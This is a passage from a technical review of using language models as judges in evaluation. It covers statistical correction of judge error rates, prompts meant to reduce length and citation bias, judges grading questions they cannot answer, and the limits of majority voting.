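PPI could also give the right answer here if the developer set its weight to 1/J, but Fiedler shows that this makes it the same as Rogan-Gladen. The judge's pass rate moves by only J times the change in the true score, so any method that works from the change in pass rate must divide by J. Reusing old labels this way gives an imprecise estimate. With 200 old labels and 1,000 new verdicts, the Rogan-Gladen estimate in this example has a standard error of 6.3 points. A developer could get the same precision by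 labelling about 63 of the new answers, without assuming anything about the judge.

The weak point in the reply is its assumption that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both batches. This may not be true if, for example, the new answers are longer or come from another model. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest measuring error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers. Each group then needs enough labels of its own.

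### One set of labels for two models

The same assumption is riskier when a developer compares two models. The developer could halve the number of labels needed by labelling only the existing model's answers and reusing the judge's measured error rates for the new model. Fiedler tested how inaccurate this can be.

Let Δsensitivity and Δspecificity be the judge's error-rate differences, meaning its rate on the new model minus its rate on the old one. If the developer uses the old model's rates, the new model's corrected score will be off by

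(x × Δsensitivity − (1 − x) × Δspecificity) / J

where x is the new model's true score and J comes from the old model. If the judge's sensitivity is only 5 points lower for the new model, at a true score of 70%, the error is about 6 points at J = 0.6 and 18 points at J = 0.2.

Fiedler simulated two models with a true gap of 5 points. When the judge's J differed between them by just 0.05, confidence intervals based on shared labels missed the true gap too often, even with a moderately good judge. When J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction was more biased than the uncorrected judge. Weighted PPI with separate labels for each model kept coverage close to the intended 95% as J varied.

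He then compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. He used the answer key in place of human labels. The labels for a random third of the questions served as calibration data, and the shared correction used only those for Qwen. In math and biology, J ranged from 0.09 to 0.67.

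This table shows Gemma's score minus Qwen's, in percentage points, for Mistral Large. Weighted PPI used the same total number of labels as the shared correction, while separate Rogan-Gladen used twice as many.

| Subject | True difference | Raw judge | Rogan-Gladen, shared | Rogan-Gladen, separate | Weighted PPI, separate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Math | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
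| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | −13.0 | +1.1 |
| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | −7.3 | +4.4 |

In biology, Gemma was actually 4.8 points ahead, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind. The 95% interval ran from 19 to 49 points behind, so a developer who trusted it would have been very confident that the worse model was better.

The error arose because the judge wrongly failed about 25% of Gemma's correct reasoning, compared with 1% of Qwen's. By the formula above, this difference would lower Gemma's corrected score by about 46 points, which accounts for most of the gap between its true accuracy of 77% and its corrected score of 24%.

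With shared error rates, the correction only divides the raw difference by J, so it could not have fixed the sign. The judge's raw scores already favored Qwen by 12.7 points, and dividing by a J of 0.38 widened the gap to 33. In law, the judge's errors on the two models happened to cancel, so the raw difference was nearly correct and the correction inflated it.

Separate Rogan-Gladen corrections avoided the confident mistake in biology, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points. Weighted PPI got the direction of the gap right but overestimated its size. Fiedler takes these results as a sign that no method is safe when J is so low.

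An unlucky split of the questions probably explains this better. The published intervals imply that Gemma got about 81% of the calibration questions right and Qwen about 68%. That 13-point gap is much larger than the 4.8-point gap on the test questions. Weighted PPI gives a poor judge little weight, so the method's estimate stayed close to the calibration gap, as a plain average of the labels would have.

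Math is more worrying for a developer who checks the judge first. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, J was 0.64 for one model and 0.67 for the other, and the interval for the difference easily included zero. The two models were almost exactly tied, but the shared correction put Gemma 5.7 points behind Qwen, with an interval that excluded zero.

### Limiting the judge's error rates

Another approach allows a little bias to reduce noise. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) starts from maximum likelihood, which estimates the true score and the judge's two error rates by choosing the values that best explain all the data. With few human labels, many combinations of these values can explain the judge's pass rate about equally well, so the fit may produce implausible error rates.

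The method first uses the human labels to find a plausible range for each rate, then restricts the fitted rates to those ranges. If people marked 20 answers as failures and the judge caught 16 of them, its fitted detection rate would have to be between about 67% and 87%. More labels narrow the range.

These are 75% ranges, so each should miss the true rate about a quarter of the time, which causes the bias. Shen and colleagues report a mean squared error up to about 9% lower than that of other methods that don't divide the outputs into groups. A version that groups outputs by judge confidence and sets a separate range for each group had up to about 30% lower error than the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

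For an unbiased average, cutting squared error by 9% has the same effect as collecting about 10% more labels, and cutting it by 30% has the same effect as collecting about 43% more. These gains are useful, but they are the best cases. The method also can't add information about the judge, because the ranges come from the same labels the fit uses.

### What to check before correcting

The first thing to check is J, together with its interval. On a balanced task with equal error rates, the 95% margin of error for J is about

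1.96 × √((1 − J²)/n)

where n is the number of human labels. For a judge with a J of 0.35, this is 0.26 with 50 labels, 0.13 with 200 and 0.06 with 1,000. The values of J in Chen and colleagues' Arena test came from fewer than 50 labels each, so they could hardly distinguish a poor judge from a moderately good one.

A large set of labels can also contain too few bad answers to measure specificity precisely. If 95% of a model's answers are good, 200 random labels will include only about 10 bad answers. A specificity of 0.80 measured on those 10 would have a margin of error of about 25 points. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set, with perhaps ten good and ten bad answers, and using the judge's error rates on it to decide how many more of each kind to collect. This works only if the developer has some way to find bad answers before people label them.

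To compare models, the developer also needs J for each model and an interval for the difference in J. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for every model, and treats an interval that excludes zero as a strong warning against sharing labels between models. An interval that includes zero is much weaker evidence in favor of sharing, as the math results showed. With 200 labels per model and a J near 0.6, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.16, but far smaller differences can distort a close comparison.

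This check removes much of the reason for sharing labels, because it requires labels for both models. A developer who has both sets can use weighted PPI on each model separately, using the split version if there are only a few dozen labels. Rogan-Gladen makes sense mainly when new labels are unavailable and there is good evidence that the judge's error rates have stayed the same.

If the interval for J includes zero, there is no clear evidence that the judge's verdicts contain any information. Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's biology answers, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.25, even though Fiedler had 239 calibration questions. In that case, the developer should report only the average of the human labels.

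## Telling judges to ignore length, style and citations

Presentation debiasing changes a judge's individual verdicts, whereas statistical correction adjusts only their average. The developer either tells the judge not to reward length, style or citation format, or fits a model that removes the effect of such a feature from the judge's choices. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, advises developers to have judges penalize unnecessary length.

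Telling a judge to ignore length, style and citations takes almost no effort and requires no human labels. If it works, it also makes statistical correction more efficient. Raising a judge's correlation with people from 0.50 to 0.60 would raise the maximum sample efficiency factor from 1.33 to 1.56. But the instruction can also make the judge worse, and a developer can't detect this without human labels.

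### The same answer with and without citations

Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, tested instructions to ignore length, style and citations with TraceJudgeBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer displays its sources and the other is plain. Most of the questions come from HotpotQA, where each answer depends on several linked facts. The main judges were GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash. They judged each pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

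In the simplest pairs, both answers have the same content. In one pair, both answers say that Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality and give the same evidence, but one repeats it in a citation block. The right verdict is a tie. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with the citation block 85.8% of the time, Claude 50.9% and DeepSeek 47.2%. With a strict instruction to disregard citations, all three called a tie every time.

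Length doesn't explain the judges' preference for answers with added citations. When the researchers added filler instead, each judge chose the shorter answer at least 92% of the time.

### When a tie is a mistake

Other pairs differ in quality. In 100 of them, both answers reach the same correct conclusion, but the plain one gives all the supporting evidence and the cited one leaves out a step. For example, one question asks where descendants of the Black Seminoles settled. Both answers name Coahuila, Mexico, and give evidence about a people called the Mascogos, but only the plain answer includes the fact that connects the Mascogos to the Black Seminoles. Two annotators, who didn't know which answer was meant to be better, both preferred the plain one in 91 of the 100 pairs. In another 100 pairs, the plain answer was only slightly more specific, and both annotators preferred it in only one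 pair.

A tie is therefore correct when the content is identical. When the difference is slight, a tie may reflect the same uncertainty that people have. When people see a clear difference, a tie means the judge has missed it.

Zhao, Wang and Chen tried five increasingly strict prompts. This table shows how often each judge picked the better answer on the 100 pairs with a missing step. Nearly all the other verdicts were ties.

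| Instruction, in brief | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Gemma 3 12B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Pick the better answer | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |
| 2. Don't favor an answer just for looking cited | 100% | 97.5% | 96.5% | 99.5% |
| 3. Ignore citation format, length and polish unless they add something necessary | 99% | 91% | 82.5% | 97% |
| 4. Judge correctness first, then use support and reasoning as a tiebreaker | 99% | 71.5% | 79% | 43% |
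| 5. Call a tie if correct answers differ only in presentation, support or reasoning | 2% | 11% | 15% | 52% |

The fifth prompt tells the judge to call a tie on exactly this kind of pair, so the collapse in the last row is unsurprising. The third and fourth prompts are better evidence because they resemble instructions that developers really use. The fourth tells the judge to prefer the better-supported answer, yet Claude still called a tie in 28.5% of verdicts.

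Those ties hardly matched the pairs that people found difficult. Claude called a tie in at least one order on 42 pairs, and the annotators had called a tie on only 5 of them, compared with about 4 if Claude's ties had been placed at random. The damage is limited, though, because the published figures imply that Claude picked the better answer in the other order on 27 of the 42 pairs. If a tie counts as half a win, the better answers would score 86% instead of 100%. The measured gap between two systems would shrink, as it does with a low Youden's J, but not reverse.

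The second prompt seems to offer the best trade-off. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the weaker, cited answer in 50.5% of the pairs with a slight difference, DeepSeek in 24.5% and Claude in 10%. The second prompt cut all three figures to zero and reduced performance on the pairs with a missing step by at most 3 points. It may be less effective on pairs with identical content, for which the researchers published results only for the ordinary and strict prompts.

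How much a strict prompt reduces a judge's accuracy also depends on the task. In 50 pairs of answers to financial questions, the weaker answer skipped a step in the arithmetic. With the fourth prompt, DeepSeek picked the better answer only 46% of the time, while Claude picked it 94% of the time.

A developer who tests a prompt only on obvious mistakes would miss this loss. When one answer was wrong, the three main judges chose the correct one at least 93% of the time, although the published figures come from a two-step method called TRACE.

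In TRACE, the judge turns both answers into bare records of their conclusions, supporting facts, reasoning and gaps, then compares the records without seeing the original answers. On the pairs with a missing step, all five judges tested this way picked the better answer at least 96.5% of the time. TRACE also removed most of the citation effect. When GPT-5.5 compared the same system's output with and without citations, it chose the cited version in 371 of 400 comparisons with an ordinary prompt and called a tie in all 400 with TRACE.

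This costs five to six times as much as a single verdict. The first step also lists missing support, so much of the judging may happen before the comparison begins, as Zhao, Wang and Chen acknowledge.

### Why verdicts alone can't separate bias from quality

The developer in these tests knew that a citation block added nothing. Length is harder to handle, because a longer answer is sometimes better. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that the judge's own verdicts are not enough to determine how much of its preference for long answers is bias.

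They use a standard model of pairwise judging, in which the judge prefers answer a to answer b with probability

σ(q(a) − q(b) + c × (x(a) − x(b)) + k)

In this formula, q is an answer's quality, x is a feature such as length, c is how strongly the judge rewards that feature, and k is its preference for whichever answer comes first. As before, σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If we add d × x to every answer's quality and subtract d from c, for any number d, the changes cancel and the model predicts exactly the same verdicts.

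Suppose a judge prefers a long answer (x = 1) to a short one (x = 0) 73% of the time, once order effects are removed. That corresponds to a total of 1 inside σ. Three explanations fit equally well:

| Quality of long answer minus short answer | Reward for length (c) | Predicted preference for the long answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 73% |
| 0 | 1 | 73% |
| −1 | 2 | 73% |

More verdicts don't help, and neither do more answers, because each new answer brings its own unknown quality. Xu and colleagues checked this on 48 sets of real verdicts. They changed c, refitted the qualities, and found that the model fitted the data exactly as well as before, even with 26 times as many comparisons. (Order bias is different, because a developer can show the same two answers in both orders.)

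Any method that removes a length effect using only verdicts must therefore make an assumption, usually that quality and length are unrelated. The method then treats any rise in scores with length as bias. If better answers really are longer, it also removes some of the credit they earned for quality.

Xu and colleagues measured the effect on recall, the share of the truly best candidates that the judge's ranking recovers.

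| Test | Reference | Recall before | Recall after removing the length effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SummEval, news summaries | Human scores | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Nectar, seven answers per prompt | GPT-4 rankings | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Answers with elaboration added at random, five cheaper judges | Number of true and false statements | 0.50–0.80 | 0.76–1.00 |

People gave longer summaries higher scores on SummEval, so the method penalized good summaries. Nectar is weaker evidence because its reference comes from GPT-4, which also scores detailed answers higher. The lower agreement there may show only that GPT-4 and the judge both favor longer answers.

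In the third test, the researchers added empty elaboration to answers regardless of their quality, so the assumption was true by design. Recall rose by 0.20 to 0.32 for the five judges. Only two of the five gains were statistically significant on their own, partly because the other judges had just three to five sets of answers each. Most of the stronger judges already found all the best answers, so their recall could not rise.

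If a developer tells the judge to ignore length and fewer long answers then win, the verdicts don't show whether the judge has become fairer or has stopped giving credit for useful detail.

A low correlation between length and verdicts doesn't prove that a judge is unbiased, because a judge that prefers longer answers can still show no correlation if the longer answers in a dataset happen to be worse. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found correlations below 0.011 for all 21 judges it tested on MT-Bench with a single prompt. But two of those judges strongly preferred longer answers in a controlled test in *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026; not the 2024 paper of that name by Thakur and colleagues). On 50 pairs where the longer answer mostly added filler, Llama 3.3 70B chose it 44 percentage points more often than the shorter one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it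 40 points more often.

The newest judges may penalize length instead of favoring it. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, told judges including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 to ignore length. Padding the worse answer changed at most 3 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, while padding the better one changed 10 to 19. The judges may have been right to switch, because both answers were correct and the better one was mainly clearer, an advantage that padding could erase. The study also didn't test the judges without the instruction, so we can't tell whether it caused the effect. Still, telling these judges to penalize length further would be risky.

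### Gains on MT-Bench

Soumik's main experiment, which compared ways of reducing bias in five judges on 400 MT-Bench items, had more encouraging results. The main strategies were asking for a verdict with the answers in both orders and recording a tie if the verdicts differed, scoring the answers on a rubric, reasoning step by step, and combining all three. None of these strategies told the judge to ignore style.

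| Judge | Agreement with people, simple prompt | Best strategy | Agreement with best strategy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | Combined | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | Combined | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | Combined | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | Both orders | 66.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | Both orders | 66.7% |

Five combinations of judge and strategy gave statistically significant gains: the first three rows of the table, step-by-step reasoning for Claude (7.3 points) and both orders for Gemini 2.5 Flash (4.7 points). Three of the five remained significant after an adjustment for testing 20 combinations, though two did under another test. The gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were too small to distinguish from zero with 400 items.

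These improvements in agreement are real, but they may not come from less biased verdicts. Soumik also measured how much more often each judge chose an answer formatted with headings and bullet points over the same content in plain prose. For Claude, the combined strategy produced the largest gain in agreement in the study but raised this gap from 68 to 73 points. Step-by-step reasoning alone cut the gap to 49 points but improved agreement less.

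Ties probably explain some of the gains. People called a tie on 97 of the 400 items, while Gemini 2.5 Flash called only 17 with the simple prompt, so at least 80 of its verdicts had to differ from theirs. The combined strategy raised its ties to 65. On LLMBar, a benchmark where one answer is always better, the same strategy raised Flash's agreement by only 1 point and lowered that of GPT-4o, Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro by between 7 and 13 points. Claude is an exception, because its ties fell from 98 to 50 on MT-Bench and its agreement rose on both benchmarks.

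### Checking the cue and the judge

Reducing a judge's bias toward presentation cues such as length, style and citations helps when the developer knows that a cue is irrelevant and the judge can still distinguish better answers from worse ones without it. Whether these conditions hold depends on the task. For example, citation format doesn't affect whether a trivia answer is correct, but poor citations make a literature review worse.

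People can help decide whether a cue matters. Soumik had two annotators choose between formatted and plain versions of 30 answers. They picked the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of the five model judges picked it 73% to 97% of the time. The sample is tiny and Soumik was one of the annotators, but the result suggests that most of the judges choose formatted answers more often than readers would.

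A developer can measure how strongly a judge responds to a cue such as length by writing each answer twice, once tersely and once with elaboration. The quality terms then cancel, so the developer can estimate c from how often the longer version wins. Xu and colleagues confirmed that this works with four judges. But the estimate applies only to the kind of added text tested. GPT-4o-mini always preferred elaboration that sounded authoritative but penalized obvious filler.

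Human labels can also separate bias from quality. On one part of LLMBar, where the worse answers are designed to look attractive, GPT-4o-mini chose the longer answer 40% of the time, compared with 13% for people. Xu and colleagues used the human labels to fit a correction for length and format, which raised the judge's agreement with people from 58% to 86%. On ordinary pairs, where the judge and people favored longer answers about equally often, agreement went from 94% to 93%.

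A developer with only a few trusted labels can use them to decide whether to correct a judge's ranking. Xu and colleagues applied the correction only if the corrected ranking agreed with the labels at least as well as the original did. With 10 or more labels, this rule never applied a harmful correction in 6,000 trials at each label count, though the trials reused 60 sets of answers, so the true failure rate could be as high as 6%. But the rule accepted useful corrections only 34% of the time with 10 labels and 59% with 40.

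No correction helps much if the judge can't recognize quality. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, the weakest judge in the same study, found 12% of the best answers before correction and 8% after. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn, 2026) corrected small judges' tendency to favor particular numbers, but the average correlation with human ratings of chatbot helpfulness rose only from 0.13 to 0.14.

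Before adopting an instruction, a developer can test it on two small sets of pairs of responses. In the first set, the responses in each pair should have identical content in different formats, so the judge should call a tie. In the second, people should have confirmed a real but moderate difference between the responses, so too many ties would show that the instruction is too strict.

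## Judges grading questions they cannot answer

A judge that isn't biased by length or style can still fail to identify the correct answer. This is most likely on questions the judge would get wrong itself, and there will be many of these when the model being tested is better than the judge. The theorem about weaker judges limits how many human labels such a judge can save, but it doesn't show how the judge's verdicts change on questions it can't answer.

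In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured how well model judges grade questions they cannot answer. They collected six models' answers to 40 math and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and 160 new questions about business and finance. Three analysts with finance degrees marked each answer correct or incorrect, using a human-written reference answer. The researchers dropped the 13% of answers on which the analysts reached no clear verdict.

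They then made 604 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, and asked five of the models to pick the correct one. Because these models had also answered the questions themselves, the researchers could separate the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it had answered incorrectly. The table shows each judge's kappa with the analysts. The judge's prompt contained either no reference answer, a reference answer written by the judge, or one written by a human.

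| Judge | Questions it got right: none / own / human reference | Questions it got wrong: none / own / human reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 / 0.86 / 0.92 | 0.30 / 0.16 / 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 / 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.39 / 0.35 / 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 / 0.88 / 0.91 | −0.08 / −0.08 / 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 / 0.69 / 0.78 | 0.21 / 0.14 / 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 / 0.53 / 0.77 | 0.13 / 0.02 / 0.56 |

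If chance agreement on these pairs is 50%, GPT-4o picked the correct answer about 89% of the time on questions it could answer and 65% on those it couldn't. So it sometimes recognized a correct answer it had failed to produce, while Phi-4 did no better than chance.

An overall agreement rate can hide this drop. At those rates, GPT-4o would judge 87% of pairs correctly on a benchmark where it could answer 90% of the questions, but only 77% on one where it could answer half. Developers replace easy benchmarks with harder ones as models improve, so a judge that did well on the old questions may do much worse on the new ones.

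Some of the gap may come from judges favoring their own answers. When GPT-4o's own answer appeared in a pair, it was the correct one if GPT-4o had got the question right and the incorrect one if it had not. A judge that always chose its own answer would therefore do better on the questions it could answer. But this preference may just be the judge repeating, when it grades, the mistake it made when it answered.

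Difficulty can't fully explain why judges grade poorly on questions they answer incorrectly, because GPT-4o's kappa on those questions rose to 0.83 when it had a human-written answer. The questions are also harder, though, and perhaps any grader would struggle with them.

### What a reference answer changes

A judge given a reference compares two answers instead of working one out itself. Overall, Qwen 2.5 7B with a human-written reference agreed with the analysts more than the much stronger GPT-4o did with model-written references.

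Reference answers that the judges wrote themselves helped only on questions they could already answer. On the questions they got wrong, kappa fell slightly for four of the five judges and did not rise for the fifth. A wrong answer in the prompt probably makes the judge more likely to grade by it.

The analysts saw the same human-written references as the judges, which may have raised agreement, since an incorrect reference would probably have led both to the same mistake. This is unlikely to matter much here because the researchers checked each business and finance answer at least twice, but references in other benchmarks were checked less carefully. GPT-4 wrote MT-Bench's reference answers for math and reasoning, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 were incorrect or inconsistent. One gave a triangle's area as 0 instead of 3 because of a sign error.

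Giving a judge a wrong reference answer can be worse than giving it none. Wrong references led judges to fail many correct answers, while unrelated references did not. Judges occasionally detected that a reference was wrong and overruled it.

Reference answers written by GPT-4o worked nearly as well as human-written ones once people had confirmed that they were correct. Using them could save a lot of work, because each business and finance question took about an hour to create. The same reference can also be used to grade every model's answer to a question, while calibration labels apply only to the outputs that people labelled.

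Newer judges can agree closely when they have reference answers. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 marked 1,116 responses to science questions against reference answers and disagreed on only one. The responses appear to be Gemini's own, and only about 45% were correct, so Gemini could apparently grade many questions it couldn't answer. But the study compared the judges only with each other, not with people, so both could have misread the same references.

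*Idea First, Code Later* (2026) compared its model judge with a human expert. Gemini 3 Pro graded plans for solving competitive programming problems, using a correct plan as the reference. It agreed strongly with the expert on whether a plan was correct, moderately on why a plan was wrong, and less on how serious the error was. The judge can check a plan's correctness against the reference, but the reference doesn't specify how much each kind of error matters.

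### From JudgeBench to the judges of 2026

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested judges on hard questions without human graders. The researchers took exam questions, logic puzzles, competition math and programming problems, all of which a program could mark. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and they kept the questions it got right only some of the time. For each one, they paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. Both answers came from the same model, so a judge couldn't rely much on differences in style.

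GPT-4o picked the correct answer in 56.6% of the 350 pairs. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as wrong, so a judge that guessed at random each time would be right in both orders only 25% of the time. Tan and colleagues therefore understate the result when they describe it as slightly better than random guessing.

Models trained to reason at length did much better. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75.4%, and o3-mini scored between 70.6% and 80.9% depending on how much reasoning it did. By March 2026, small judges had caught up with some of these models. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) reports 73.0% for a trained judge with 8 billion parameters, about the same as DeepSeek-R1's score in the original paper.

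The strongest judges of 2026 still make many mistakes on harder tests. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) tested how well models find errors in individual reasoning steps on the Hard2Verify benchmark, and scored them by balanced F1 out of 100.

| Judge | Balanced F1 |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 69.4 |

When Opus 4.6 reported an error, it was right 82% of the time, but it found only 62.5% of the errors. A developer who accepted every step it did not flag would let through more than a third of the faulty steps.

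The ranking of judges changes from test to test, so a developer can't choose a judge for a new task from a single leaderboard. Gemini 3.1 Pro came well behind GPT-5.4 on Hard2Verify. But it led *RankJudge* (2026), a synthetic multi-turn benchmark, with a rating of 1959 compared with 1867 for GPT-5.5, even though GPT-5.5 had generated and verified the test material.

### Whether better models are better judges

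Models that write better answers also tend to be better at judging them. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, ranked 15 models in both roles, treating GPT-4o's preferences as correct. They ranked the models as writers by how often GPT-4o preferred their answers to those of a fixed older model, and as judges by their agreement (kappa) with GPT-4o's verdicts. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.971 on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests, and 0.839 on AlpacaEval.

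Those figures exclude the comparisons, about half of the total, in which GPT-4o changed its verdict when the order of the answers was reversed. With those comparisons included, the correlations were 0.793 and 0.743. Correlations were generally lower with weaker oracles, as expected if weaker oracles give noisier verdicts.

GPT-4o was a strong oracle, but because its judgments set the standard for both answers and verdicts, a model that resembled it would do well at both answering and judging. When Liu, Liu and Cohan turned the judging test into a benchmark, an earlier version of GPT-4o ranked second under GPT-4o's labels, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first under labels from a newer Claude model.

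Another of their results avoids this problem because it uses human preferences for both measurements. They ranked 23 models by how well they agreed with clear human preferences between answers, then compared that ranking with the models' positions on Chatbot Arena. The correlation was 0.813, which is good evidence that better models tend to be better judges of answers to ordinary requests. But the models ranged from Gemma 2 2B to Gemini 2.0 Flash, and almost any two abilities would correlate over such a wide range.

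The relationship is looser among strong models. On *RankJudge*, Claude Opus 4.7 ranked below Claude Sonnet 4.6, although Opus was Anthropic's leading model at the time. Opus used 549 tokens per comparison, about a third as many as Gemini 3.1 Pro, so perhaps it reasoned too little. That can't be the only factor, because many middling judges used 7,000 to 10,000 tokens.

These correlations also compare whole models rather than individual questions. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly and grades 80% of answers correctly may be failing on the same 20% in both tasks.

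### Accuracy and the order of answers

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (July 2026), Yang, Hou and Yang audited eight judges: four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax M2. On LLMBar, judges that changed more of their verdicts when the order of the answers was reversed tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.957). The smallest Qwen3 changed 32.0% of its verdicts, and the MiniMax models changed 11.7% to 14.7%.

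Part of this correlation follows from how accuracy is calculated. A judge that changes its choice when the order is swapped is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it scores 50% on that pair. If it does this on 32% of pairs, it can't average more than 84% across the two orders. The sample is also only eight judges, which gives the correlation a 95% interval of about −0.77 to −0.99, and models from the same family aren't really independent observations.

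Accurate judges could still be sensitive to the order of the answers. The newest release, MiniMax-M2.7, had the highest accuracy (85.7%) of any judge on PandaLM, another set of answer pairs with human labels. But on LLMBar it changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order was swapped, the most of the four MiniMax releases. In a separate test of 27 models listed by Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*, the most consistent model changed 19.8% of its verdicts.

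Larger models weren't more accurate on every benchmark. The largest Qwen3 model reached 67.8% accuracy on LLMBar, compared with 46.3% for the smallest, but the two were about equal on PandaLM, at 76.9% and 77.9%.

### Why more votes add so little

A developer with a weak judge might ask it several times and take the majority verdict. Yang and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-1.7B on LLMBar's 419 pairs:

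| Votes | Accuracy observed | Accuracy if the votes were independent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 46.3% | 46.3% |
| 3 | 47.5% | 44.5% |
| 5 | 48.2% | 43.1% |

Four extra votes gained about eight pairs, too few to distinguish from chance. The values in the last column are calculated, and they fall because this judge was wrong more often than right. Independent votes make the majority verdict more reliable only if each vote is right more than half the time.

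A better judge shows more clearly what shared errors cost. Yang and colleagues modelled the votes by letting the chance of a correct vote vary from question to question. The error correlation, ρ, measures how much it varies. At ρ = 0, the judge has the same chance of being right on every question, so extra votes correct many of its mistakes. At ρ = 1, it always votes correctly on some questions and always incorrectly on the rest, so extra votes change nothing. For a judge that is right 80% of the time, their model gives these results with five votes:

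| Error correlation (ρ) | Accuracy of the majority |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 94% |
| 0.20 | 87% |
| 0.50 | 82% |
| 0.70 | 81% |
| 0.95 | 80% |

On LLMBar, ρ was 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges and 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges, so taking five votes would raise accuracy by about one point at most. The model's predictions were typically within a point of the observed accuracy, while predictions that assumed independence were off by 8 or 9 points.

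Mixing judges from different families also helped less than independent votes would have. *Reasoning Jury* found that mixed panels helped mostly by catching errors that one judge had missed. This should work best with judges like Opus 4.6, which miss many errors but are usually right about the ones they report.

Debate between judges produced much larger changes, but perhaps no real gain. When Qwen3-4B debated GLM-5.1, accuracy rose 24 points between the first round and the final verdict, to 89.7%. GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% alone, so using it without the debate would have worked as well. Yang and colleagues also warn that their program counted unreadable first-round replies as votes for the first answer, which may have exaggerated the improvement.

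### When checking is easier than solving

The case for using a weaker judge is that checking an answer can take much less skill than finding it. It takes some time to find two prime numbers that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works. If a task's answers are this much easier to check than to find, a judge could grade models that are much better at the task than it is.

Tan and colleagues tested the idea by asking four models to solve the JudgeBench questions as well as judge them.

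| Model | Math: solved / judged correctly | Coding: solved / judged correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 59% / 75% | 74% / 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61% / 66% | 88% / 64% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 68% / 70% | 67% / 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38% / 64% | 64% / 26% |

(The published table seems to have Llama's math and reasoning scores for solving in each other's columns, because 63.27% is possible with 98 questions but not with 56. The figure here is the corrected one.)

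The models judged math answers more accurately than they solved the problems, but in coding they wrote correct programs more often than they recognized them. The comparison is rough, because a judge chooses between two answers while a solver has to produce one, and there were only 56 math and 42 coding questions. The coding result is still surprising. One likely reason for it is that the judges could only read the programs, not run them, although o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting still judged all 42 coding pairs correctly.

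A good test makes it unnecessary to judge an answer by reading it. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) pooled the attempts of every system on the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks. At least one attempt had succeeded on 98.9% of the tasks, so a perfect checker could reach that score by picking the right attempts. Ordinary judges often gave competing attempts the same score and couldn't tell which had worked.

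A written proof helps a judge less than a test does, because the judge still has to follow each step, and strong judges miss many errors on Hard2Verify. An ordinary program can check a proof written in a formal language, without any model's judgment.

Rubrics are less dependable. On *Legal Research Bench*, GPT-5.4 passed 66.3% of rubric items and the expert majority passed 67.7%. Its agreement with the experts was high, and easy questions don't explain this, since kappa fell by only 0.01 when the developers left out four questions on which nearly every verdict was the same. But *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested many leading models on detailed rubrics for research reports and coding, and found substantial noise in their verdicts. Taking the majority of several verdicts consistently helped, but each extra verdict helped less than the one before.

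### The parts of research review that a judge can check

Some parts of reviewing a research paper are easier to check than to do, although the check usually leaves a harder question open.

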